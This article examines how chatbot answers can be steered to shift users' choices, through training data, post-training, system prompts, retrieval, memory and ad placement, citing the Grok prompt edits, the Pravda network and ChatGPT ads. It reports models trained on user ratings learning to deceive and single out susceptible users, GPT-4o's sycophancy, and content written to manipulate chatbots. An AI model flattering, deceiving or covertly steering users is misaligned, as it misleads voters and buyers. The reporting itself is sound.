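# Manipulating user preferences through persuasive AI and its threat to free elections, a free press and fair competition

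## What does it mean for a chatbot to manipulate what people want?

Persuasive AI is software that can change what people believe, prefer or do through the language it produces. The most widely used kind is the chatbot, or assistant, a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok that answers in conversation and is built on a large language model (a statistical model of text). People consult chatbots about what to buy, what to read and how to vote. The company that runs a chatbot, called the provider, has the most direct control over its answers because it decides how to train, instruct and finance it. Advertisers, governments and people who write web pages can also have some control. Steering means any deliberate change to a chatbot's answers that serves someone's commercial or political interest, whether or not the user knows of it. Some steering is open and harmless. The worry is steering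 that users cannot see or judge, on a scale large enough to affect elections, the press and markets.

### How an answer comes about, and who asks for one

Engineers first train a chatbot's model on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, then adjust its behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards in a stage called post-training. When a user opens a conversation, the provider places a system prompt before the user's first message. This prompt, which the user usually cannot see, contains standing instructions about tone, forbidden topics or perhaps products to mention. For some questions the program also fetches web pages or documents, a step called retrieval. The model then writes its answer piece by piece, as a continuation of the instructions, the fetched pages and the user's question. Finally, the provider decides what appears around the answer, such as links, product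 pictures or a sponsored box. The same question can yield different answers because the model picks each piece of text from a range of probable continuations. A user who reads one of these answers cannot tell which stage a given phrase came from.

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site DoNews in December 2026 (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). The company had announced 900 million in February. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the leading uses are practical guidance, writing and information-seeking, and that the largest category outside work is "asking", meaning seeking information or clarification.

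Surveys by the Pew Research Center give more detail for the United States. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day. About four in ten adults search for information this way, a quarter or fewer seek medical advice, and one in ten use chatbots for emotional support. Fewer people use chatbots for news than for information in general, and fewer still for information about an election. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that by August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, but 65% never did and only 1% preferred to get their news that way. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that in October,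 three weeks before the midterm elections, 8% were using chatbots for information about those elections.

These figures understate how many people read text written by language models, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that about 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who would never ask a chatbot about a candidate may still read an AI summary about one.

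### Beliefs, preferences and choices

A traveller looking for a hotel has beliefs about the hotels on offer (one is near the station, another is noisy) and preferences about the stay (quiet matters more than price). A chatbot's answer can alter the traveller's choice by changing the beliefs or the preferences, and sometimes without changing either much. If the answer leads the traveller to think that a noisy hotel is quiet, they book the wrong room even though their preferences haven't changed. If a long conversation about rooftop pools makes the traveller care about pools, their preferences have changed. A tired traveller may just take whichever hotel is listed first.

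Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between preferences and beliefs. "I want the hotel by the river" usually expresses a preference for quiet or a view, combined with a belief that the hotel offers it. The distinction matters because accurate information can correct a false belief, but someone who has come to care about pools has not made a mistake that needs correcting. Researchers can record a booking or a vote, but they cannot tell from that alone whether the person's wants have changed. They would need to see whether the new preference persists in later choices made without the assistant's involvement.

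### Persuasion, manipulation and plain error

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a widely used account that defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weak point in how that person decides. An influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

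This separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons for the other person to weigh, and from coercion, which removes the acceptable alternatives and whose victim knows what is happening. Deception is one kind of manipulation on this account, since planting a false belief is a covert way to direct a decision. A manipulator can also play on guilt or desire, or present true facts in an order that invites the wrong conclusion. Only some nudges, the small changes to a setting that make one choice more likely, count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues regard a nutrition label as innocent because it informs people openly. They find a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified by its benefits.

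In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, knows exactly why the advertisements appear and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. Klenk thinks the marketers have manipulated her even though she saw through them. If manipulation had to be successfully hidden, a sales pitch would stop being manipulative as soon as the customer noticed the trick, even though the salesman had done nothing differently. Klenk also warns that requiring manipulation to be hidden encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating manipulators.

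Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons there may be for doing so. The carelessness is about the method. A parent may have excellent reasons for wanting a child to wear a coat, and care about the child's reasons too, but use a trick because it works faster than an explanation. Klenk accepts that this is manipulative but leaves open whether it is wrong.

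Susser and colleagues answer that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can take that into account like any other consideration. They add that what looks like open manipulation is usually a failed attempt at concealment. This answer is plausible for a single guilt trip from a relative, but weaker for someone like Zaire, whose knowledge did not protect her.

For chatbots, each account captures something that the other misses. Suppose that a provider rewards its model during post-training whenever a conversation ends in a booking, and the model drifts towards flattery because flattered users book more. Nobody at the company planned the flattery, so it is hard to find the covert intention that Susser and colleagues require. The case easily meets Klenk's test, because the company wanted bookings and did not care whether the method gave users any reasons. But careless influence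 is so broad that it includes most advertising jingles, and it does not single out what people fear most about a trusted adviser, a bias they cannot correct for. A working definition that draws on both accounts is that manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or by getting round the person's own judgement.

Manipulation also differs from plain error. Chatbots sometimes make false claims that benefit nobody, such as saying that a hotel has a swimming pool when it does not. Such an error can change a person's choice as much as a lie can, but nobody intended that result. A consistent bias does not prove that someone steered the model, either. A model may favour large hotel chains only because its training text mentions them more often.

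### One request for a hotel

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon within walking distance of a conference, for under €150 a night. Two hotels fit the budget. The Alba costs €110, stands on a quiet street and is a twenty-minute walk from the conference. The Miramar costs €145 and is five minutes away, above a row of bars.

An assistant giving honest advice names the Alba first, because the traveller asked for quiet, and mentions the Miramar for anyone who minds the walk more than the noise. The traveller can check each step of this reasoning and disagree with it. With labelled advertising, the answer stays the same, but a box marked "sponsored" appears beneath it with a picture of the Miramar. Some providers have begun to sell this format. The traveller knows that somebody paid for the box and can discount it. On the hidden-influence account, this is not manipulation,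 provided that the label is clear and the payment has not changed the answer. Klenk would also ask how the advertisement works. A picture chosen only because it makes people click, regardless of whether it informs them, could still be manipulative.

Biased emphasis is harder to classify. In this version, the assistant describes the Miramar first, spends three sentences on its breakfast terrace and "lively" surroundings, and adds that the Alba is cheaper but a long way out. Every statement is defensible, but the order and choice of words push the traveller towards the hotel that fits the request less well. If the Miramar's owner paid for that push, the traveller has no way of knowing. In the deceptive version, the assistant says that the Miramar is on a quiet street or that the Alba is full. This is the clearest wrong of the four and also the easiest to expose, because the traveller can check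 a map or a booking page.

A chatbot that recommends hotels has to list one of them first. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that whoever arranges the options on a menu or in a cafeteria will influence the choice, intentionally or not. An answer that favours one hotel is therefore not proof of steering. Identifying steering requires knowing why the answer favours that hotel and how the traveller would have chosen without the interference.

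### The steering effect

That comparison can be written as a formula:

steering effect = P(choice | steering) − P(choice | untouched answer)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The untouched answer is the answer the same model would have given to the same question without the deliberate change. It need not be neutral or even good.

In an invented case, 300 of 1,000 travellers who ask the Lisbon question would book the Miramar after the untouched answer, and 420 would book it after the steered one. The steering effect is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. Steering did not produce all 420 bookings, since the hotel would have had 300 without it. The 12 points are a net figure. If the steered answer won over 150 travellers and put off 30 others who disliked its tone, the effect would still be 12 points, although 180 people had chosen differently.

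The second term in the formula is normally unobserved, because each traveller receives one answer and makes one choice. The hotel's owner sees bookings rise but cannot tell how much of the increase came from the chatbot and how much from a busy conference season. An outside researcher usually does not know what the untouched answer would have been, and a single sample would not settle it because answers vary from one occasion to the next. Randomly assigning many people to steered or untouched answers and comparing the two groups gives the average effect, but does not show which individuals were influenced. A provider can run this comparison on its own users at any time, while outsiders generally have to build an imitation assistant and recruit participants.

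A large steering effect does not prove manipulation. A prominent, accurate warning about a fire hazard might halve a hotel's bookings through honest persuasion. The formula measures only how far choices moved, so whether the means were fair has to be judged separately.

### The intention economy

*Beware the Intention Economy*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in December 2024, is the best-known statement of the idea that companies might build a market around such effects. In it, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn argued that the trade in people's attention could give way to a trade in signals of what they intend to do. Both work at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Penn as a historian of technology.

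*Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) starts from the attention economy, in which websites gather an audience and sell access to it. In a passage that the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes in *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy* (2025), the paper notes that advertisers can already buy attention in the present, through automated auctions for space on a web page, or in the future, by reserving next month's billboard. Conversations with an assistant would give companies something else to buy. People tell an assistant about their plans, worries and half-formed wishes, and their phrasing reveals more than they state outright. A provider could use these signals to forecast what each user is likely to want, and let companies bid to influence it. The assistant would then raise the subject at a suitable moment, in words fitted to the user's vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery. In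 one example, an assistant recalls that a user complained about overwork and offers to book a film ticket that the two had "talked about". The paper argues that the same methods could be used to influence the choice of a hotel or a political candidate. Borrowing a phrase from the writer James Williams, it says they would affect what people "want to want" as well as what they want.

They cite as evidence company statements and products summarised in a University of Cambridge press release. In 2023, OpenAI asked for data "that expresses human intention". The same year, a director of product at Shopify, which makes software for online shops, spoke of chatbots coming in to get "the user's intent". The head of the chip maker Nvidia has spoken publicly about using language models to work out intention and desire. Meta released a dataset for research on human intent in 2021. Apple's App Intents,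 a framework that connects apps to the voice assistant Siri, lets developers supply predictions of what a person might do later, so that Siri can suggest it. Meta's program CICERO reportedly plays at a human level in Diplomacy, a board game that requires players to infer each other's plans and talk each other into alliances.

This evidence supports part of the argument. CICERO is a sign that software can combine inference about intentions with persuasive dialogue, at least within the rules of a game, and App Intents is a working channel for predictions about users. But predicting that someone will want coffee at eight and offering to order it is different from auctioning that prediction to rival cafés, and none of these examples documents such an auction. Chaudhary and Penn based their conclusions on a close reading of technical and critical literature. They did not measure any effect on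 people's choices, and they called the intention economy "more aspiration than reality", so their paper is best read as a forecast about incentives.

One objection is that none of this is new. Conversable Economist, only partially persuaded by the paper, points to Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders*, a 1957 book about how business, media and politicians shape people's desires. Search engines, too, have long sold advertisements against queries that signal intent, such as "hotel Lisbon". Chaudhary and Penn concede the resemblance to better-targeted advertising, but reply that language models make it possible to intervene on "a higher order of user intentionality". In other words, an assistant can help form the purpose that a search query would only record.

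A chatbot has opportunities to influence people that a billboard lacks, because it can ask follow-up questions and be mistaken for a disinterested friend. Only experiments, not company documents, can show whether these opportunities lead to larger effects than those of ordinary advertising. Susser and colleagues recall that in 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents describing an alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied ever using this to target advertisements. The episode shows that commercial interest in people's inner states is older than chatbots, and that a company's description of what it can do is weak evidence of what it does or how well it works.

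### What elections, the press and markets require

In the University of Cambridge release, Penn urged people to consider what a market in intentions would do to "free and fair elections, a free press, and fair market competition". All three depend on the information people receive.

Free elections require a secret ballot and an honest count. Voters also need accurate information about how to vote and what the candidates propose, a real chance to hear the competing sides, and some way of knowing who is trying to persuade them.

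A free press requires that journalists can publish without a government or company deciding what they may report. Readers must also be able to find the reporting and see who produced it, and enough of them must reach the publisher to fund the work.

Fair competition requires sellers to win customers through price and quality. Buyers must be able to compare offers and recognise paid recommendations, and a firm that controls the comparison must not secretly favour its own products or partners.

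## Who can tilt a chatbot's answers, and at which points?

People can tilt a chatbot's answers at six points: the training data, post-training, the system prompt, retrieval, the chatbot's memory of the user, and the screen layout. The provider has at least some control over all six. People who write for the web can influence the training data and retrieval, advertisers can pay the provider, and governments can use law or pressure. One new line in a system prompt can alter millions of answers within minutes, though someone may later find the line. A slant in the training data builds up over months and leaves investigators no single place to look.

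### Training data

Providers choose the text that a model learns from but write very little of it. Much of it comes from the open web, so anyone who publishes in bulk, such as a state that controls a country's newspapers, has some influence over the models trained on it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models the same questions about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English, and got more positive answers in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom, which supports their view that the cause is state control of the press rather than what Chinese speakers would write even without censorship. The Chinese government did not need access to any provider to have this effect, and may not have intended it, since it was shaping the press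 for human readers long before chatbots existed.

Developers can filter the training data they collect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes how the developers removed websites on blacklists of disinformation sources and domains under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. As far as they knew, nobody training a language model had taken such steps against Russian state propaganda before. Filtering also changes what the model learns, and users normally see neither the blacklist nor the pages it removed. Most large providers keep their training data private. Even a researcher who had all of it would struggle to trace one sentence of an answer back to the articles behind it.

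### Post-training

During post-training, the provider decides which of the model's answers to reward. This affects the model's tone, which questions it refuses and how it responds when asked to name a candidate. According to a 2026 report by NOTUS, a Washington news site, Anthropic has written that it trains its model Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth. A company with other aims could use the same method to reward a slant. The effects of this training are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as text, so outsiders can only compare answers and guess at the cause.

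A provider can also train a manipulative model without intending to. If training rewards users' approval, the model learns whatever wins approval, and flattery often wins it more easily than good advice. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 by training models on ratings from simulated users, in settings including therapy-style conversations, bookings and political questions. The models learned to deceive users and exploit their weaknesses because this raised the ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so a provider that checked only average behaviour would have missed the manipulation. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but gives little evidence of how often it happens with real people.

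A milder version did reach real people. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the other rewards that kept flattery in check. The update tilted answers towards what each user already thought, rather than towards anyone seeking a sale or a vote. But a sponsor could make use of a chatbot that people like for agreeing with them.

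### The system prompt and the case of Grok

Rewriting a system prompt costs almost nothing and requires no retraining. The provider controls the prompt, and a business that builds its own service on the model can usually add instructions. Because the prompt is ordinary text, anyone who obtains a copy can read the exact instructions.

The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on his social network X. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok had been instructed to avoid claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed the instruction and that the company's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for it.

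On 14 May, a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok gave them and then began a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). For several hours, it brought up the discredited claim of a "white genocide" there in reply to unrelated questions. When one user asked why, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. SpaceDaily reported that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had earlier accused the country's leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

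xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company blamed an employee, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025), and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It then began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, IT-Online reported. It also promised stricter checks and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. The only account of who did this and why comes from the company itself. Even on that account, one employee was able to change what Grok told everyone on X. People noticed because the instruction worked so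 badly. If it had affected only answers about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

xAI itself made the changes of the following months. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises a test in which New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, using the different system prompts that xAI had written over time. In May, Grok had declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June, after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, xAI had instructed it to be "politically incorrect", and it answered that the left was linked to more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects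 political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) points out that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

This is stronger evidence than a collection of screenshots because the reporters kept the questions fixed and varied the instructions. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which lacks these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Those answers are close to what Grok would write without steering, which outsiders rarely get to see. The test did not measure whether Grok's answers changed anyone's mind.

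Other changes closely matched Musk's views. When asked to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Grok first said misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular themes, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In July, Fortune (2025) linked a new complaint about a rightward tilt to an instruction to assume that some media information is biased. xAI could not control the results precisely. That month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction for about a week.

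Grok also deferred to Musk when no instruction seems to have required it. The news agency AFP reported that Grok 4, released that July, looked up Musk's posts on X before answering some political questions, such as which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that the system prompt was responsible, since Grok readily recited its prompt. He guessed that the model connected a request for its opinion with the company that built it, and so with the company's owner. If that is right, publishing the prompt would not have revealed the cause.

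Chatbots still differ politically. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol three times whom to vote for in each of 479 US races, and told them not to hedge. Among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok the Republican 92% of the time. Both models often refused. When Convovo listed the candidates and turned off web search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the races. Convovo used the developers' interface, and the consumer apps declined to answer the same question. The two models differed greatly when pressed to choose, but the test does not show whether the difference comes from training data, post-training or the web pages that each model found, or that either company wanted it.

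### Retrieval, and writing for machines

When a chatbot searches the web, its provider decides which index to search and how to rank the results. Website owners decide whether the provider's software can access their pages, and whoever writes the pages controls what they say. Generative engine optimisation, also called answer engine optimisation, means writing or placing web content so that chatbots cite it or repeat its message. To appear in an answer, a page has to be accessible to the provider's software, match the searches the chatbot generates from the user's question, and contain a passage that is easy to reuse. Optimisers work on all three, and also try to get their message onto other sites that chatbots already cite.

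Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, collect measurements of how much web content can tilt a chatbot's answers. In one study, adding citations, quotations and statistics to a page made it up to about 40% more visible in generated answers. In another, manipulated web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. Both figures measure changes in the generated answers, which buyers may still ignore.

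In 2026, American politicians began publishing online text to influence chatbots' answers. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) focuses on Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had only basic information about Lloyd. When Lloyd's team asked one about the primary, it recommended the opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. Lloyd then added a question-and-answer page to the campaign website, following advice from CampSight, a tool made by the progressive group Run for Something. Afterwards, the chatbot favoured Lloyd. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' political answers, found that new text on Wikipedia could reach a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

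Some firms offer campaigns much more than a page of questions and answers. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages, material for YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. It would then track the chatbots' answers and keep altering the content until the answers reflected the candidate's platform. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, so there is no sign that it bought the service. Across the industry, fees run from hundreds of dollars a month for monitoring to tens of thousands when they include consulting and media purchases.

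People disagree about how much control this gives candidates. Jordan Haines, Run for Something's chief technology officer, who also promotes the idea to candidates, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that they have "an immense amount of control". Beth Simone Noveck, a professor who studies democracy and AI at Northeastern University, told The New York Times that the models' unpredictability makes the process very hard to control. Lloyd's before-and-after comparison cannot settle the matter, because a chatbot may name a different candidate the next time anyway. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that suggests a plausible middle position, commissioned by Orchestra, a public relations firm aligned with the Democrats. Chatbots repeatedly cited the detailed, clearly labelled policy pages of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic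 senator from Georgia, but across all the answers they mostly cited news coverage.

Run for Something's researchers found that popular chatbots often left out paywalled publications and news companies that had sued AI firms, NOTUS reported. For a while, chatbots asked about the Senate race in Mississippi did not list the Democrat, because so little well-organised information about the candidate existed. Filling such gaps improves answers, and a candidate's own page is open persuasion when the chatbot cites it as such. A paid article on a site that looks independent is closer to manipulation, because the reader can't see from the link that someone paid for it.

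Made-up claims can get through as well. *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (BBC, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a journalist planted a false claim about hot dogs to see whether chatbots would repeat it, and found companies using similar tricks on a massive scale. In May, Google reworded its spam policy, under which it can demote or remove offenders in its search results, and called the change a clarification. *Google's AI is being manipulated* also reports that, the week after the change, a search specialist got Google to tell people that he was good at building sandcastles. This was easy partly because nobody else had written about his sandcastles, whereas a false claim about a well-known product would have to compete with thousands of honest pages.

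### The Pravda network

Competition between pages also matters for state propaganda. In February 2024, the French government agency Viginum exposed a group of more than 190 websites, now known as the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian material across Europe in many languages. Investigators later counted more than 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024. Because it made little effort to reach human readers, they inferred that its main purpose was to fill the training data of language models. A chatbot can also retrieve a page from the network and use it in an answer, even if no model has trained on that page.

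NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses, according to *TildeOpen LLM*. Lawfare reports a similar NewsGuard result from July 2024, when ten models repeated falsehoods from another Russian operation, Storm-1516, 31.75% of the time. Storm-1516 used invented local newspapers with names such as the "Boston Times".

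In 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found much less disinformation in a small test of four chatbots, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. They concluded that the chatbots probably referred to these sites because reliable coverage was lacking and the network's pages were among the few on the subject. The results differ partly because NewsGuard asks about falsehoods that it knows the network has spread, and some of its prompts take the falsehood for granted. Its figure therefore measures how often chatbots fail under difficult conditions and does not estimate how often an ordinary user meets Russian propaganda.

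NPR and NewsGuard ran a further test in July 2026 with 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, asking six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time, and left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. They cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at roughly the same rate as search engines. This suggests that chatbots are no more vulnerable to such propaganda than search engines, at least for English-language questions about claims that fact-checkers have already checked. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes on topics with many dubious sources and few reliable ones. Propagandists would therefore have the most success with obscure subjects and smaller languages.

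### Memory and the screen

Many assistants store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. The provider decides what is stored and how it affects answers, and often lets the user view or delete some of it. CampSight poses as different kinds of voter because a single mother concerned about child care may get a different answer from a pensioner concerned about Social Security. Such tailoring can be useful, but the same information could help a provider choose the argument most likely to work on each person. Qiu and Mei add that a favourable association with a brand, once stored in memory, can affect every later answer at no further cost. Because no two users have the same memory, comparing answers with a friend does little to expose this influence.

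The provider also controls the layout of the screen, including whether an AI summary appears at all. In the NPR test, Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Microsoft's Bing did so for fewer than half. Google's users could not turn the summaries off. The order of information within an answer matters too. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and noted only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. An outsider can capture all of this in a screenshot, so the screen is the easiest point to document.

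### What governments can demand

Governments rarely run the chatbots people use, but they can make demands of the companies that do. China has gone furthest. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers that serve the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard adds checks on training data and banks of test questions, including questions the model must refuse. Together, these rules affect training data, post-training and the filters on a running service.

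Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared chatbots from China with others on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese chatbots refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. This is what one would expect from China's rules, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of censored training text. Users can at least see from a refusal that something is missing, whereas a short answer that leaves out the awkward facts gives them no sign of it.

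*The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* (Roose, July 2025) describes a dispute over American conservatives' long-standing complaint that chatbots lean left. That month President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes. It covers only government purchases, but a company that trains one model for all its customers might change everyone's answers to keep a federal contract. Such a change would be hard to isolate because providers replace their models every few months for many other reasons.

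Officials can also apply pressure without a rule. In the same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to AI companies after chatbots had ranked Trump low on antisemitism, and gave them until 23 July to explain themselves, according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that two legal experts thought the companies had a strong legal position, citing a 2024 Supreme Court case about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. Bailey's letters were public, but a private phone call from an official could also change an answer, and users would have no way to find out. FIRE, an American free-speech group, therefore wants a law that would make federal officials disclose their contacts with chatbot companies about content.

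### Four levels of influence

We can know where someone intervened without knowing how deeply the intervention affects the user. Qiu and Mei, of the University of Michigan, distinguish four levels of commercial influence. Their examples are about products, but the levels also fit politics. The last two political cases in the table are invented.

| Level | Commercial case | Political case |
|---|---|---|
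| Naming a product | A user asks for a camera, and the answer names the brand that paid. | A chatbot recommends Lloyd instead of Lakins after Lloyd rewrites a website. |
| Framing a subject | An answer about tiredness, paid for by supplement makers, dwells on vitamin deficiency and neglects sleep. | Grok links the left to more political violence after xAI changes its instructions. |
| Redirecting an action | An assistant searches for a trip on Expedia and never opens Booking.com. | An answer on how to compare candidates links only to one party's website. |
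| Shaping lasting preferences | Months of advice that favours one brand make it the user's habitual choice. | Months of answers about the news treat immigration as the main test of any government. |

Qiu and Mei's measure of influence is the steering effect in other notation. They break the probability of a choice down to show where each level acts. The invented Lisbon hotels illustrate framing. Suppose that the assistant's answers dwell either on quiet or on closeness to the conference, and that 20% of travellers book the Miramar after an answer about quiet and 60% after one about closeness. If the untouched model dwells on closeness in a quarter of its answers, the Miramar's share of bookings is

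0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30.

If somebody raises the share of answers about closeness to 55%, the Miramar gets

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.42.

Bookings have risen by 12 percentage points, although the assistant's answers contain no false statements and the unmodified model might have produced any of them. Only how often each answer appears has changed, so no traveller could find evidence of the change in a single conversation.

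Redirection can be more drastic because, when an assistant acts for the user, its first choice of website limits everything that follows. If that website does not list the Alba, the assistant will not book it, however fairly it compares the remaining hotels. By contrast, a search engine that demotes a rival still leaves it somewhere on the page. At the fourth level there may be no particular answer to object to, because the influence builds up over many conversations and the user experiences the new preference as their own.

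Qiu and Mei acknowledge that most of the evidence for the three deeper levels shows only that such influence is feasible. They found little direct evidence that any company has deliberately shaped lasting preferences for profit. The advertisements that the large providers had documented by May 2026 were at the first level and appeared in labelled units that users could tell apart from the answer. A provider that refuses all advertising, as Anthropic does for Claude, prevents advertisers from paying it to influence answers, but its chatbot still reads web pages that others have written to influence it.

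## How do advertisers pay to appear in chatbots, and does the money touch the answer?

Advertisers mainly pay chatbot providers for labelled space next to an answer. No large provider has disclosed selling the wording of the answer. OpenAI's advertising business is less than a year old but has grown quickly, and the company has described in some detail how it works.

### From a US test to 89 countries

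In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" for the company, as Deda recalls in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026). OpenAI began its first test of ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. According to the company's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan. Subscribers to the more expensive plans saw no ads, and free users could turn them off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

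Within two months, more than 600 advertisers had joined and annualised revenue had passed $100 million, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. In May, OpenAI opened a self-service tool to US businesses of all sizes. Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'* reports that American advertisers could by then also reach people who had not logged in. By 31 August, annualised revenue was $1 billion, from tens of thousands of advertisers in over 40 countries, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Annualised figures project recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns since the launch, and put the number of countries at 89. The Information's *OpenAI Expands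 ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted 83.

A billion dollars a year is less than one dollar per weekly ChatGPT user. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for outcomes such as purchases, so OpenAI has a direct interest in whether people act on the ads.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In October 2026, OpenAI described how it selects ads, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) sets out the steps. Suppose the traveller from the earlier example asks ChatGPT for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects) and uses them to search an index of ads. A language model trained for this purpose then interprets the conversation and picks out candidate ads, perhaps for two hotels and a luggage shop. The system may also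 draw on past chats, depending on the country and the user's settings.

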